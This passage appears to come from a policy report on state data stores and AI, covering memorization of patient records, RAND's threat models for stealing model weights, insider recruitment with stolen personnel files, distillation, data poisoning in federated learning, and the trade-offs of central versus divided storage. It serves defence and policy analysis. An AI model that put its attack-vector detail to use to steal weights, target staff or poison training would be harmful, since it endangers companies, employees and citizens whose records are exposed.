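Of these datasets, the German hospital records most resemble a real state store, and attacks recovered the fewest names from them. One hospital is too little to generalize from, since the result could reflect the task, the small models or the simple attack. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for models trained on coded health records instead of text. The tests try to distinguish a model that has learned how an illness usually develops from one that has stored a particular patient's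 history.

A ministry that reports only an average leakage rate could miss the people most at risk. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which membership inference was barely better than chance overall but almost perfect for some patients, who more often belonged to under-represented groups.

Memorization may cause harm even when nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) shows, with heart traces, chest X-rays and health records, that including a patient's old data in training can pull later predictions toward that patient's earlier state of health. The AI model that Germany uses in its national breast cancer screening program learned from 1.2 million mammograms of women in the population it now helps to screen. If it has the same bias, it could be slower to flag a new tumor in a woman whose earlier scans were clear. The study did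 not test this model, but the program could check for the bias by comparing the model's accuracy for women whose scans were in the training data with its accuracy for other women.

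## Threat models: stealing model weights

A thief who copies the weights of a model trained on state records also gets whatever records the model memorized. Stolen state records might also help someone reach weights that an AI company guards closely. Nobody has publicly documented such a theft, so most of the evidence comes from threat models.

People who write threat models start with something worth stealing and work out how someone could take it, rather than tracing the cause of a breach that has already happened. They therefore have no count of real thefts to check their estimates against.

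### RAND's security levels

The most influential threat model for AI theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by an American research organization. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Most of the vectors had precedents in attacks on other computer systems. The report also includes some that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said had happened in secret.

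The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Attackers | Level meant to stop them | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | SL2 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
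| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | SL3 | Tightly restricted access to the weights, an insider threat program |
| OC4: ordinary operations by leading state agencies, with about 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states, with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | SL5 | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except in production use |

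Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND judged in 2024 that no organization could yet achieve SL5. Good protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for poor protection against another. If a company guards its main copy of the weights perfectly but leaves a second copy on a neglected server, a thief can take that one.

### How RAND estimated feasibility

The researchers scored how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, for more than 80 percent. Experts gave initial estimates, commented on the combined scores and then discussed them in workshops. The final scores are rough averages of their opinions. The table gives RAND's scores for the vectors most relevant to government data stores.

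| Way of getting closer to the weights | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting at devices outside the office | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Going through a vendor with access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
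| Imitating the model from its answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 5 for extortion means that one attempt would very probably bring a top spy agency closer to the weights of an average technology company with SL1 protection, not that the agency has an 80 percent chance of getting them. If a theft took three steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, the whole operation would succeed about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). But if an agency made ten independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 89 percent of the time. RAND estimated that the most capable countries could run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

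The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed more about states. Their estimates for bribery, extortion and other human methods varied widely, and stolen personnel files would help most with those methods. But they agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

RAND did not analyze how to protect training data, partly because companies often buy it or collect it from public websites and so don't have exclusive control of it. That reason doesn't apply to tax returns or hospital notes.

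### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes AI company engineers, data center operators and government specialists, is trying to work out how to build what RAND described. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., March 2026), builds on an existing catalog of US government security controls, with additions in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, including secure buildings and specialized chips, because the group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

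Under the draft, the weights stay in sealed-off parts of a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on how much data can leave each part is meant to prevent theft even if the other defenses fail.

The draft also treats outside data as a possible attack. Developers would have to isolate such data until software had screened it and a person had reviewed it. At the imaginary ministry with 40 million case notes, one person spending a minute on each note would need more than 300 years of full-time work, so people could realistically check only a sample. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

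### Stealing ideas instead of weights

RAND later extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identified 44 attack vectors and defined five matching security levels. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of methods would need about an eighth of the computing for the same performance.

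An employee can memorize an idea but not a model's weights. The experts in this study rated human routes, including careless conversation, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, whereas in the 2024 scores bribery and extortion were close to infeasible for the two weakest classes. Stolen personnel files may therefore be more useful for stealing ideas than for stealing weights, since a recruited researcher can explain a method without access to the weights.

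### How secure the leading companies are

Most estimates of the companies' security levels have come from people with partial knowledge. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, put them at roughly SL3.

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (cited in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (cited in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

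Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair criticism of any outside rating, but Anthropic's own August risk report is consistent with RAND's. In it, Anthropic said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer met that standard. This admission is better evidence than the outside ratings, because Anthropic knows its own systems and had little to gain by understating their security.

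Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies spend too little on security because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily when its rivals do not will fall behind them.

### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 a group of unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day the company began a limited release. In July the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026).

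On October 9, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

The same month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

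Outsiders have only the companies' word that the weights were untouched in October. But both incidents fit the view that weights are harder to take than other secrets. A hidden microphone picks up plans and ideas, and business software holds information about staff and customers. A foreign recruiter could also learn some of what is in a government personnel file from salary records, which would be more up to date. Nobody has reported that government records played a part in any of the four incidents.

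### Recruiting or blackmailing staff

No published investigation connects a breach of a government data store to the theft of a model, but this is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief can also run stolen weights in private, so the victim may see no sign of the loss.

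Both steps of this route have precedents. Thieves have taken personnel files from OPM, the Pentagon and the FBI, and spies have long bribed or threatened people with access to secrets. RAND's examples of insiders include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow and said money was his only motive. Another is Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America. RAND also cites an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. The inference is that someone would combine the two steps, using stolen files to choose targets at an AI company.

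Those files would be more useful for recruiting some employees than others. A list of debts might point to someone like Hanssen, but it would not reveal Montes's politics. Health records could expose an addiction or illness that an employee wants to hide, and a population register could show where their parents live.

Files from OPM, the Pentagon and the FBI mostly describe people who work or have worked for the government. They may still cover some of the people who guard model weights, because RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for security staff with experience dealing with intelligence agencies. Many people with that experience will have filled in the clearance forms stolen from OPM.

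Tax, health and immigration records would cover far more of a company's employees. Thiergart said foreign citizens make up an extremely high proportion of the technical staff at US laboratories. Immigration files often list relatives abroad, whom a hostile government could threaten.

How much the files would help a thief also depends on how many employees can access the weights. Suppose 1,000 people at a company have access and 5 percent of them have serious debts. A thief with everyone's financial records would have about 50 people to approach. If the company cut access to 30 people, the thief would have only one or two. Some of RAND's experts wanted a cut of that size, while others thought it unnecessary or impractical.

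RAND's scores suggest that stolen government records would change little for the strongest attackers. Extortion by OC5, RAND's most capable attacker category, already gets the top score of 5 without those records. They would probably help a criminal group more, since it has no intelligence service to find people's weaknesses.

Better security could also create more of these files. The SL5 draft has five tiers of staff vetting, and at the top two tiers the company interviews both the employee and their references. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can be good enough or whether governments must take part. If governments took part, the results would probably go into a clearance database like the one hackers stole from OPM.

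### Stolen logins and contact details

Intruders often get in with someone else's valid login. RAND uses the OPM breach as an example of an attack through a vendor, and the intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic in April and July also involved other people's access. So this route has many precedents, but nobody has reported an intruder using login details from a government store to get into an AI company.

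Most government data stores don't hold passwords for other organizations' systems, but the names and addresses in a population register could help a fraudster pose as a colleague or find an employee's home. Home computers are a weakness. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, which started with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer.

Some agencies and contractors store login details carelessly, as Michoacán and Veritone did. These details would help a thief steal model weights only if an AI company's employee had an account with the agency or contractor and used the same password at work. A hardware security key, which RAND recommends for sensitive tasks from SL2 upward, would stop a thief who had only the password.

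### Models stored next to the records

If an agency trains a model in the same cloud account that holds its records, one administrator's login may give access to both. RAND gives finding a less secure copy some of the highest scores in its report, including 5 for both classes of state attacker. Its examples involve data rather than AI models, such as a Department of Veterans Affairs laptop that went missing in 2006 and was later recovered. It is a fairly small step to infer from ordinary data breaches like these that model weights could be stolen the same way.

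A model held by a government agency may not be worth stealing. Fine-tuning a freely downloadable model adds some specialized skill and perhaps some memorized records, but a thief who only wanted a capable model could download the original. Weight theft becomes a serious threat when a company installs one of its best unpublished models on an agency's own computers.

Limits on outgoing data protect weights much better than they protect records. Copying the 800 gigabytes of weights in Trinity Large through a connection limited to 10 megabits a second would take more than a week. Copying all 11 million entries in Denmark's population register through the same connection would take about 45 minutes, at about 300 bytes a record. An agency that keeps both in one place therefore needs separate protection for the records, such as limits on how many each login can look up.

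### Governments with early access to models

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government can access leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether agencies receive the weights or only send questions to a model on the company's computers.

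If agencies only send questions to the model, an intruder with an official's login could use it, and perhaps collect its answers to train an imitation, until someone noticed. The contractor incident in April was of this kind. If agencies receive the weights, attackers could also steal them from the government.

People who received model weights legitimately have leaked them before. RAND counts one or arguably two cases in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time, and cites models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone soon posted it online. Mistral's chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its models. Neither recipient was a government, but these are the closest precedents for any of the routes because the weights themselves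 leaked.

Government involvement could also make AI companies more secure. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government should treat the security of AI labs as a national security responsibility and not leave it to private business decisions. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to share threat information with companies and test the companies' defenses with realistic attacks.

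Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a year. If it gives a copy to an agency with a 2 percent chance of theft, the combined risk rises to about 7 percent, even though the agency is more secure. If the agency also helps the company cut its own risk to 2 percent, the combined risk falls to about 4 percent. So early access is safer when the agency helps the company improve its security, and safer still if the agency never holds the weights.

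### Easier ways to get a capable model

An attacker may not need to steal a model's weights, because a developer can collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said Chinese AI companies were doing this to leading American models. In 2024, RAND gave distillation a score of only 2 for ordinary state operations but warned that the score could change very quickly. The agencies' statement suggests that the score is now too low.

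Models with published weights are even easier to obtain. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A criminal who wants help writing scam emails or attack software can download one of these models.

Theft also becomes less necessary over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, which steadily increases the number of people with a reason to acquire it. RAND quotes an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million to train. If better methods kept halving the computing required every eight months, matching it two years later would cost about $25 million even without cheaper chips, so a thief would mainly gain time.

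Getting a model's capabilities sooner could still matter a great deal to a state. The SL5 draft is mainly for a company whose AI does nearly all of its research, and such a company might keep its best model for its own use. Outsiders could then neither query the model to distill it nor download it. A rival government that was unwilling to wait would have to target the weights or the people who work with them, and records of those people's debts, illnesses and families would be more useful to it than they are now.

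## Comparing central and divided data stores

Records of people's debts, illnesses and families are valuable to spies and criminals however a government stores them. Security specialists disagree about whether pooling the records increases the risk, partly because they don't all compare a pooled store with the same alternative.

### The case against pooling

In June 2025, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued against pooling government data in his *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*, published on Schneier on Security. He said DOGE's merging of agency databases was creating a "honeypot" for America's adversaries. He compared separate databases to offices in a building where each person's key opens one door. After a merger, a stolen key opens every room, more people carry keys, and thieves have more reason to break in.

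Some of Schneier's evidence is about carelessness. Shortly after DOGE staff received accounts at the federal labor relations board, someone using a Russian internet address tried to log in with the correct usernames and passwords, and the system blocked the attempts. The same thing could have happened at an agency that did not share its data.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit, compared a single pooled database (a "warehouse") with linked databases (a "federated" system) in a July 2026 report. According to MeriTalk, CDT concluded that both raise similar risks, because a federated system can do much of what a warehouse does. Each new way to access the data is another chance for a mistake or software flaw to expose it. In a warehouse, an intruder at one agency might also reach data that other agencies contributed.

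In an interview with *Science News*, Jessica Ji of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, raised a related concern about using AI tools on consolidated health, financial and personal records, according to CSET's summary, *The U.S. government wants to go 'all in' on AI* (2025). Schneier, CDT and Ji all base their arguments on how access works, and none of them measured whether pooled stores have more breaches than divided ones.

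### The case for one well-kept store

The best official argument for pooling is in *Better, Broader, Safer* (Goldacre and Morley, 2022), a review that Britain's health secretary commissioned from the Oxford researcher Ben Goldacre. It recommended a small number of secure platforms, called trusted research environments, where analysts work on patient records without removing them. Goldacre told Digital Health that the old system vetted people strictly because approved analysts could download millions of patients' full medical histories to their own machines. The vetting caused long delays and did nothing to protect the data once it had been downloaded.

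Goldacre was therefore comparing one guarded store with a store plus many unmonitored copies. If 100 research teams each hold a copy, and each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is 63 percent. Schneier also objected to unmonitored copies, so he and Goldacre agree more than their conclusions suggest.

Small stores are often neglected as well. Estonia's National Audit Office examined ten local governments and found that they did not protect data as the rules required. The office warned that unfixed local weaknesses could cause much greater damage elsewhere because the local databases exchange data with national ones. According to ERR News' *Local councils IT security entirely inadequate, National Audit Office finds*, nobody had a full picture of what data the councils collected or had analyzed its security.

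The closest statistical evidence comes from universities. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, studied 504 American institutions over four years. Those that made IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches, and the benefit seemed larger at universities with many different systems and suppliers (Maryland Smith Research, 2020). The universities chose their own arrangements, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The result also supports central standards more than central storage, because the study measured who made the decisions, and one security office can set rules for many separate databases.

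National stores also don't always get the money and attention that the argument for centralizing assumes, as OPM's weak logins showed. Estonian auditors found significant security deficiencies in several of the country's critical databases, according to ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care*.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a government holds ten million records, either in ten separate stores ("silos") of one million each or in one central store. Each silo has a 5 percent chance of a breach in any year. The central store is better defended, so its chance is 3 percent. A breach exposes every record in the store.

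| | Ten silos | One central store |
|---|---|---|
| Average records lost per year | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 40% | 3% |
| Records lost in one breach | 1 million | 10 million |
| Chance that a given record is stolen within ten years | 40% | 26% |

On these numbers, the central store is safer for the average person, but a failure there affects everyone. A government might still reasonably prefer divided stores, because a country can cope with a leak of a million records more easily than with the loss of its whole register.

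The result depends on the central store's 3 percent yearly risk. If the larger store drew enough extra attackers to double that risk to 6 percent, it would lose an average of 600,000 records a year, and the silos would be better. Nobody has measured how much extra attention a pooled store attracts.

Outside users change the numbers much more. Suppose 1,000 companies and offices can log in to the central store, and each has a 0.1 percent chance a year of having its login stolen. The chance that at least one login is stolen in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. To keep that chance to 3 percent, each user's chance would have to be about 1 in 33,000, which is implausible for a two-person firm with weak passwords. But a stolen login is a disaster only if it opens the whole store. If each login could reach just 10,000 records, intruders would get about 10,000 records a year on average.

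### What the sums leave out

The table counts every record as equally harmful, but records are more useful to a thief when they can be joined. If the silos hold ten kinds of record about the same million people, such as tax, health and housing files, each person's records form 45 possible pairs. A breach of the central store exposes all 45 million pairs, so at a 3 percent annual chance of a breach, the average loss is 1.35 million pairs a year. With silos, a thief must breach two of them to get both records in a pair. If breaches are independent, the chance that two particular silos are both breached in the same year is 0.25 percent. The average loss is then 112,500 pairs a year, a twelfth of the central store's, although the silos lose more records on average.

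That advantage of silos shrinks with time, because thieves keep what they steal. Over ten years, each silo has a 40 percent chance of being breached. If all the stolen files were combined, as they tend to be in China's social engineering databases, the thieves would hold about 7.2 million pairs on average, compared with 11.8 million from the central store. Separation mostly delays thieves, which helps more with facts that go out of date, such as addresses, than with genomes.

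In August 2026, intruders stole records from Latvia's road traffic agency, CSDD. Lāsma Dilba, deputy director of the country's data regulator, said the risk was greatest for people who also appear in public sources such as land registers and officials' declarations, according to Daily Baltic's *Data combining raises biggest risk after CSDD cyberattack* (2026). Criminals could combine these sources with the stolen records to build detailed profiles. Keeping the agency's records apart from the land register would not prevent this, because anyone can search the land register.

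The calculations also assume that silos fail independently. Ten agencies that use the same file-transfer program can all be breached through the same flaw in one week, and one attacker can break into many agencies in turn, as happened in Mexico.

### Estonia's separate registers

Estonia is the best-known country to have built its digital services on separate registers, which exchange data through a system called X-Road. Every member connects through a security server that encrypts, signs and logs the messages it sends. A tax official's software can request one address from the population register without holding a copy of the register. According to testimony published on openparliament.ca, the state controls how members exchange data but does not look at the data itself, and members must meet security standards before they join.

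Auditors found that last condition weaker in practice. The National Audit Office's *Administration and reliability of X-Road* describes a system that connected 1,263 information systems at the end of 2020 and carried nearly 133 million queries in one month. The auditors judged it generally reliable, with one significant interruption caused by its central parts in three years. But some agencies shared data without a written agreement, and none of the agencies examined checked whether a private company had adequate security before letting it in; they relied on the company's word. X-Road had 525 private members. If each had the illustrative 0.1 percent chance of having its access compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be 41 percent. Denmark's breach came through this kind of gap, so moving to X-Road would not by itself have prevented it.

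In July 2021 a man in Tallinn downloaded 286,438 identity-card photos, roughly one for every five residents. He forged digital certificates to impersonate each person on a service that let people download their own photos. Estonia's Information System Authority (2021), which ran the service, said the flaw had existed for several years. On July 16 a certificate company warned the authority about unusual traffic, and on July 21 the authority found the cause and closed the service.

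The authority said the theft was limited to photos because Estonia keeps its databases separate. But it also said the thief never got into the database, only into a service that returned one photo per request. The same service connected to a merged national database would also have returned only photos, so the service's limits probably protected people more than the separation did.

A single login can give access to data held in separate stores. Estonian banks each hold their own customers' account data, but an enforcement register lets officials query all of them. When the register replaced an older system in January 2024, agencies that had used the old one received access automatically, according to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*, and they made tens of thousands of bank queries in 14 months. In July 2025 Ülle Madise, the chancellor of justice, who reviews whether officials respect the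 constitution, found that agencies had obtained this data without a proper legal basis. One of them, the Financial Intelligence Unit, had viewed about 2,000 full statements when the law allowed it only basic account information, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. ERR News' *Justice chancellor* reported that Madise wanted rules on what officials may see, how long they may keep it and when they must tell the customer.

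The bank data was stored separately but could be accessed centrally. An AI agent with logins to ten registers would also centralize access to them. Ireland's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-IE, warned in its *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) that agents often hold powerful logins and connect to databases, and that a compromised agent could take data and move into other systems. Few of the Irish public bodies it surveyed had monitoring designed for AI.

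Private suppliers can undo the separation too. More than 300 Estonian health providers kept patient data in the system of one company, Innovaatik, which serves dentists, so a single break-in could expose data from all of them. Police arrested a man in September 2026 on suspicion of downloading data from the system since late June, including identity codes and health details, according to *Keskkriminaalpolitsei pidas kinni mehe, keda kahtlustatakse patsientide andmete ebaseaduslikus allalaadimises* (Tähismaa, 2026).

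### Letting people see who looked

Estonia's most distinctive safeguard is a data tracker that shows residents which agencies have viewed their records. It covers 22 databases, and agencies join voluntarily. In November 2026 the government approved a bill that would extend it to about 300, including police databases, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). The minister responsible, Liisa Pakosta, said the tracker had helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack.

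The tracker is especially useful for catching insiders who sell look-ups. A single look-up by a police officer doesn't stand out in traffic, but the victim can see that a police station in another town opened their file. In a mass theft, only a few people would need to check the tracker for someone to notice. Perhaps five million of the people whose records leaked in Denmark were living residents. If one in 10,000 of them had checked a tracker while the intruder was active, about 500 people would have seen a query from a company they had never dealt with.

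A tracker does little if the most sensitive users can stay out of it. In October the justice ministry cut the police and the Internal Security Service off from the enforcement register because they had missed a deadline to connect to the tracker (Daily Baltic, *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register*, 2026). The security service asked for its access back for intelligence duties and security clearances, arguing that the law did not require the tracker there (Daily Baltic, *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register*, 2026). It has a point, since a spy who could see the queries would know about the investigation. To address this, the bill would notify people after the proceedings end.

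Someone inside the agency also has to review the access logs. The National Audit Office's *Database access management*, a 2023 audit of five Estonian databases, found that only authorized people could get in. All five databases kept logs, but nobody regularly analyzed them or checked whether queries were justified. In two databases, users could see too much. For example, a welfare official in one municipality could open cases from any other. The auditors wanted to limit officials to their own residents' cases, which would greatly reduce the data exposed by one stolen login in a country of nearly 80 municipalities. The Social Insurance Board replied that the work required broad access.

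### Limits on look-ups

A look-up limit caps how many records one login can open in a given period. It is cheap, and it would have reduced the Danish breach more than any other measure. The intruder had access for nearly 22 days. With a limit of 1,000 look-ups a day and the same hit rate, they would have obtained data on about 14,000 people instead of 8.8 million. After the November breach, the ministry credited its new monitoring with stopping a thief at 11,000 people.

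The Estonian photo service needed an even stricter limit. People used it to fetch their own photos, so a few requests a day from each internet address would have been enough for a family.

Limits on look-ups don't protect a named target, whose file can be opened with one look-up. They are also weaker against an attacker with many accounts. With a cap of 1,000 records a day each, the 85 accounts that agents cracked in Taiwan could together have opened 85,000 a day. A well-designed limit therefore covers the whole organization as well as each login. AI agents that process claims in bulk will need higher caps, which makes their logins more attractive to steal. An agency could restrict each agent to the files for claims assigned to it that day, which would make the number of look-ups less important.

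### Keys kept apart from the data

Encryption scrambles records so that only someone with the key can read them. It protects against a thief who copies the files, as long as the key is kept elsewhere. If the senders of the Pentagon's files had encrypted each one with a key stored only on the recipient's computer, the intruders would probably have copied three million records they couldn't read.

Encrypted storage would not have helped in Denmark, because the register decrypts a record for anyone with a valid login. In 2015 a US homeland security official told Congress that encryption would not have helped at OPM either, where the intruders also had valid credentials. But an agency can put the keys on a separate server, with different administrators, that unlocks one record per request and counts the requests. To copy the whole Danish register, an administrator would then have to send that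 server 11 million requests, and the agency could set it to reject them after the first few thousand.

Some agencies instead remove names from records, replace each identity number with a code, and keep the list linking the two elsewhere. Goldacre and Morley wanted health officials to acknowledge that this technique, called pseudonymization, has serious shortcomings. The experiments on AI and nameless records strengthen their point, since an AI agent may work out who a detailed file describes without seeing the list.

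### Deletion dates

An agency that destroys old records leaves less for intruders to steal. Intruders at Latvia's Road Traffic Safety Directorate (CSDD) got data on 1.2 million people and about 150,000 companies and other organizations. The data came from payments made over 18 years, according to Daily Baltic's *Hackers accessed data of 1.2 million people in CSDD attack* (2026). It was taken from a table of payment receipts, according to Daily Baltic's *CSDD clients can check personal data stolen in cyberattack* (2026). *Hackers Steal Identity, Vehicle Data from Latvia's Road Traffic Safety Directorate* (Ahmed, 2026) lists names, identity numbers, license plates and addresses among the stolen details.

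If CSDD had deleted receipts after five years, the thieves would have found only about 28 percent of the payments, assuming a steady number each year. The number of people affected would have fallen by much less, because most drivers pay the agency repeatedly. Deletion would have most helped people who had sold their cars or left the country. The case for deletion is clearer for the Pentagon's transfer system, because there is no reason to keep a file there after it has reached its recipient. Automatic deletion after a week could have spared many of the veterans.

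AI training makes deletion harder because developers want long histories and models retain data they have memorized. An agency that sets deletion dates would also need to apply them to its training copies, and retrain or retire the models trained on that data.

### Secure research environments

In the kind of environment Goldacre recommended, analysts log in to a protected computer, run their programs on the records there and take away only results that staff have checked. Such an environment would have prevented the exposure of Social Security data on Cloudflare's servers if its users had no way to send files out. It offers less protection against someone who logs in as an approved analyst and reads the records on the screen, although that is far slower than copying a database.

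Checking results is practical when they are tables, because a reviewer can see and remove a row that describes one patient. Reviewers can't tell whether a model has memorized a patient's record by reading its weights. An environment that lets researchers export models therefore needs extraction tests or differential privacy during training. Alternatively, it can keep the model inside and let people send it questions.

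### Federated analysis and encrypted computing

Federated analysis leaves records where they are and runs part of the calculation at each site. For example, ten hospitals can find the average age of their patients by each sending a coordinator only the sum of its patients' ages and the number of patients. The coordinator adds the ten sums and divides by the total number of patients. This is much safer than the federated databases in CDT's report, which let other agencies see individual records.

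Totals can still reveal one person's data. If a coordinator asks for the total income of a village and then for the total without Anna, the difference is Anna's income. Hospitals and agencies can refuse questions about small groups or groups with nearly the same members. They can also add noise to the answers.

AI developers use a form of divided storage called federated learning. Each agency trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changes in the weights to a coordinator, which averages them. The records stay at the agencies, so an intruder at the center can't copy them. But in experiments, researchers have reconstructed training examples from the weight changes. The coordinator also can't inspect the records, so a clerk who plants false notes at the most careless agency can still influence the shared model.

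Federated analysis has trouble when two agencies hold different facts about the same person, since neither can calculate on its own how those facts are related. Secure multiparty computation can solve this. For example, three servers can add up salaries without learning any of them. A salary of 30,000 might be split into random-looking shares of 12,411, −5,902 and 23,491, one for each server. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the three totals add up to the combined pay. In real systems, the shares are chosen so that no server can learn anything about a salary from its own shares. In 2015 Estonian statisticians used this approach to link ten million tax records with half a million education records and study whether students who had jobs were less likely to graduate on time.

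A thief who broke into one of the three servers would have found only random numbers. The protection fails if the servers' operators collude, so different organizations should run them. Calculations on the divided data also take far more computing than ordinary ones, which is tolerable for a statistical study but a serious obstacle to training a large language model.

For large models, isolated hardware is the more practical option. A sealed part of the processor decrypts the data and works on it, and the cloud company's administrators can't read it there. This would help an agency that rents computers to train on its files. But researchers have repeatedly found flaws in these chips, and the hardware protects the data only while it is being processed. An attacker with a caseworker's stolen login could still open the records, and the finished model would memorize as much of the data as one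 trained on an ordinary machine.
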